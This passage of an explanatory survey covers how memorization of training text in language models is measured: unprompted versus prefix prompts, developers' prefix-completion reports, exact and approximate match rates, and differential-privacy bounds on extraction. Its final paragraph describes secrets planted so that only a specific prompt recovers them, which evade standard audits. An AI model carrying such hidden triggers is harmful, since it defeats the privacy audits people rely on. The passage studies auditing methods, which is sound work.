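Without a prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained a copied span, but 82% of those outputs were mostly code, such as programming exercises. Among its natural-language outputs, 8.7% contained a copied span without a prompt, compared with 6.3% with training prefixes. For Comma, the rates were 10.7% and 7.9%. Removing code shrinks the difference, but the models still copied at least as much natural language without a prompt as with a training prefix.

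A likely reason is that a model with no prompt begins with the most common openings in its training data, which include many templates and notices. Prompting it with a sentence absent from that data makes it less likely to produce them. DFM Decoder's low rate on the Common Pile without a prompt is probably due to its later training, after which it writes mostly in Danish.

The first version of the study, in June 2026, did not include the one-word or no-prompt condition. Barmina and colleagues concluded that models rarely output memorized text unless someone prompts for it. They added both conditions in an October revision, and the conclusion now holds only for sentence prompts.

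The study has weak controls for predictable text. The team searched the training data for the prompt sentences to estimate how long a chance match can be. The longest match averaged about seven tokens in the Common Pile. But the prompt sentences average only about 13 tokens, so they can't show how often a model would produce a fifty-token match without having memorized it. Outputs from a similar model that never trained on the Common Pile would be a better comparison.

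The sentence prompts are also only a rough substitute for normal use, because the models continued them as text rather than answering them as questions. For chat models, Barmina and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michael Aerni and others, in which up to 15% of the output under harmless prompts overlapped with text on the web. That study counted any shared string of at least fifty characters, which is about twenty tokens by the average for the Pile, so the 15% is not comparable with the figures in the table.

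### Memorization found with and without the training data

An outsider without the training data has to construct other prompts or let the model write freely. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, uses "extractable memorization" to mean training text that such prompts can produce. This differs from the two-part definition that Cooper and colleagues proposed. Google's first report on the Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024), calls the amount of memorized text found with training prefixes a reasonable upper bound on what outsiders can find.

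In principle, someone with the training data can try every prompt an outsider could, and many more. In practice, a tester tests a sample of passages with one prefix each, so an outsider may recover a passage outside the sample, or one that the model produces only after a different prompt. Researchers have also recovered training text from chat models whose ordinary answers did not contain it.

The rate of memorized text in unprompted output is also not a simple lower bound on the prefix rate, because the prefix rate is a share of training passages and the unprompted rate is a share of outputs. A model that opened 40% of its unprompted texts with the same licence would have an unprompted rate of 40% from a single memorized passage. Another model might be able to complete a million private letters from their openings but never begin one unprompted, so its unprompted rate would be zero. Counting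 distinct passages, as in the 2020 search through GPT-2's output, avoids the first problem but still misses the letters.

### How developers report the test

Google has included a prefix-completion test in its reports for several generations of models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* and *VaultGemma* (2025) all use the standard fifty-token prefix and suffix. VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026), the developers of AMALIA, an open 9-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese, instead split each document in half and had the model write the second half by greedy decoding.

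| Model | Prefix and suffix | Sample | What the developers counted | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50 tokens each | Even sample across training corpora | Exact and approximate matches | Other Gemma and Gemini models |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50 tokens each | Over 700,000 documents | Exact and approximate matches | Other large Google models |
| VaultGemma | 50 tokens each | About 1 million passages | Same method as Gemma 3 | Other Gemma models |
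| AMALIA | Half a document each, up to 2,048 tokens | 1,000 documents | Matching words from the start of the output | Its base model and two others |

Comparing a model with its predecessors shows whether memorization is falling, but not how often the models would complete similar text they had never seen. The Apertus team's control bucket of unseen book excerpts is better suited to measuring that.

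The measured rate also depends on which text is tested. The first Gemma models appeared to memorize much less than PaLM, an older Google model, when tested on text that overlapped little with Gemma's training data. When Google estimated memorization across Gemma's training data instead, the rates were comparable. A low rate can therefore result from testing a model on text that was mostly not in its training data, which may also have happened with OPT.

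Exact rates can miss many close copies. Google found that *Gemma 2* (2024) had memorized less than 0.1% of the tested text, and allowing approximate matches raised the rate only slightly. For Gemma 3, the approximate rate was roughly 24 times the exact rate on average. Allowing up to five edits multiplied OLMo 2's greedy rate on Wikipedia by 2.7. A large ratio can result from a very low exact rate as well as from many near-copies, so a report needs to give both rates, each with its own control.

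Google also runs an automated detector of personal information on the memorized outputs. The detector found none for Gemma 3 or Gemini 2.5. For Gemma 2, Google reported that 0.00026% of memorized data contained lower-severity personal information. That percentage is more likely a share of all the text tested than of the memorized texts. If it were a share of the memorized texts, even one text containing personal information would imply about 385,000 memorized texts and, at a memorization rate below 0.1%, more than 385 million texts tested.

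AMALIA's test compares it with its base model, EuroLLM, which did not have the additional Portuguese training. Both models matched an average of 0.70 words before their output diverged from the original, and the longest match for both was 26 words. Vinagre and colleagues concluded that the additional training had not caused meaningful memorization.

That conclusion may be too strong. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) states that the model trained on 5.8 billion tokens from an early version of the Portuguese web corpus. The finished corpus has 41 billion tokens. If the 1,000 test documents came from the finished version, AMALIA may never have trained on most of them. Two models would then score alike on those documents even if one had memorized its own training data well. With only 1,000 documents, the test could also easily miss memorization at the rates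 Google reports.

### What a low rate leaves open

Google tested VaultGemma on about 1 million passages and detected no memorization, although the model uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, which did have detectable memorization. If the passages are independent, finding no matches rules out a rate above about three in a million. A training set of 10 trillion tokens divides into 100 billion passages of 100 tokens, and at that rate a model could still complete 300,000 of them.

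An average also doesn't show who is affected. *Leak It* (2026) reports that extraction is concentrated in a small number of documents, and recommends that privacy audits publish results for individual documents, including the worst cases. The overall extraction rate was slightly lower for Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, but *Leak It* found no detectable reduction in the extraction of personal identifiers between the 2.8-billion-parameter model and its deduplicated counterpart. A lower average therefore doesn't necessarily protect the people whose details a model has memorized.

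Differential privacy provides a different kind of assurance, because its guarantee also covers passages that nobody sampled. In its basic form, adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out what this implies for extraction. Let κ be the best chance of guessing a secret without its record in the training data, given a fixed number of guesses. With the record included, the attacker's chance of success is at most

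e^ε × κ

Differential privacy prevents extraction only when the text is hard to guess. With ε = 2, the chance of guessing a random six-digit code in one try is at most about 7 in a million, but the limit rises to 92% for one of eight equally likely compass directions.

Che and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation with ε = 1 and four guesses. The attacker recovered an easily guessed secret 41% of the time, but guessing alone would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. For a secret with 1,024 equally likely values, the attacker succeeded about 1% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 41% figure might conclude that the privacy guarantee had failed, even though most of the successes were guesses.

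The guarantee also weakens when a text appears in several records. For ten copies, the simplest calculation replaces ε with 10ε. At ε = 2, this raises the factor from about 7 to about 485 million, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of recovering the six-digit code, although the model may still not reveal it. In practice, differential privacy can protect texts much better than it guarantees. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model with it and extracted none of the planted texts, even with eight copies and values of ε up to 16.

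A model with a low extraction rate may still retain traces of a text. In Hubble, four copies of a passage measurably raised its likelihood but didn't make the model recite it. Che and colleagues built a more extreme case by training a model on text with 256 equally likely continuations. A membership test perfectly distinguished the planted text from unseen text, but with 16 guesses for each text, the team recovered only one of 16.

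*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that a model trained with differential privacy can still output training text even when membership inference is barely possible. Che and colleagues derived a bound showing that, under a strong privacy guarantee, extraction can have a high success rate only for text that is easy to guess.

Without such a guarantee, hard-to-guess text can escape the usual tests too. Che and colleagues planted short secrets that a particular prompt recovered nearly every time. The models almost never completed these secrets from their own prefixes, so a prefix-completion test would have missed them, and the strongest standard membership test found fewer than a quarter. Because this setup required control over the training run, it is evidence that a developer could hide memorized text from an audit, but not that ordinary training often does so.
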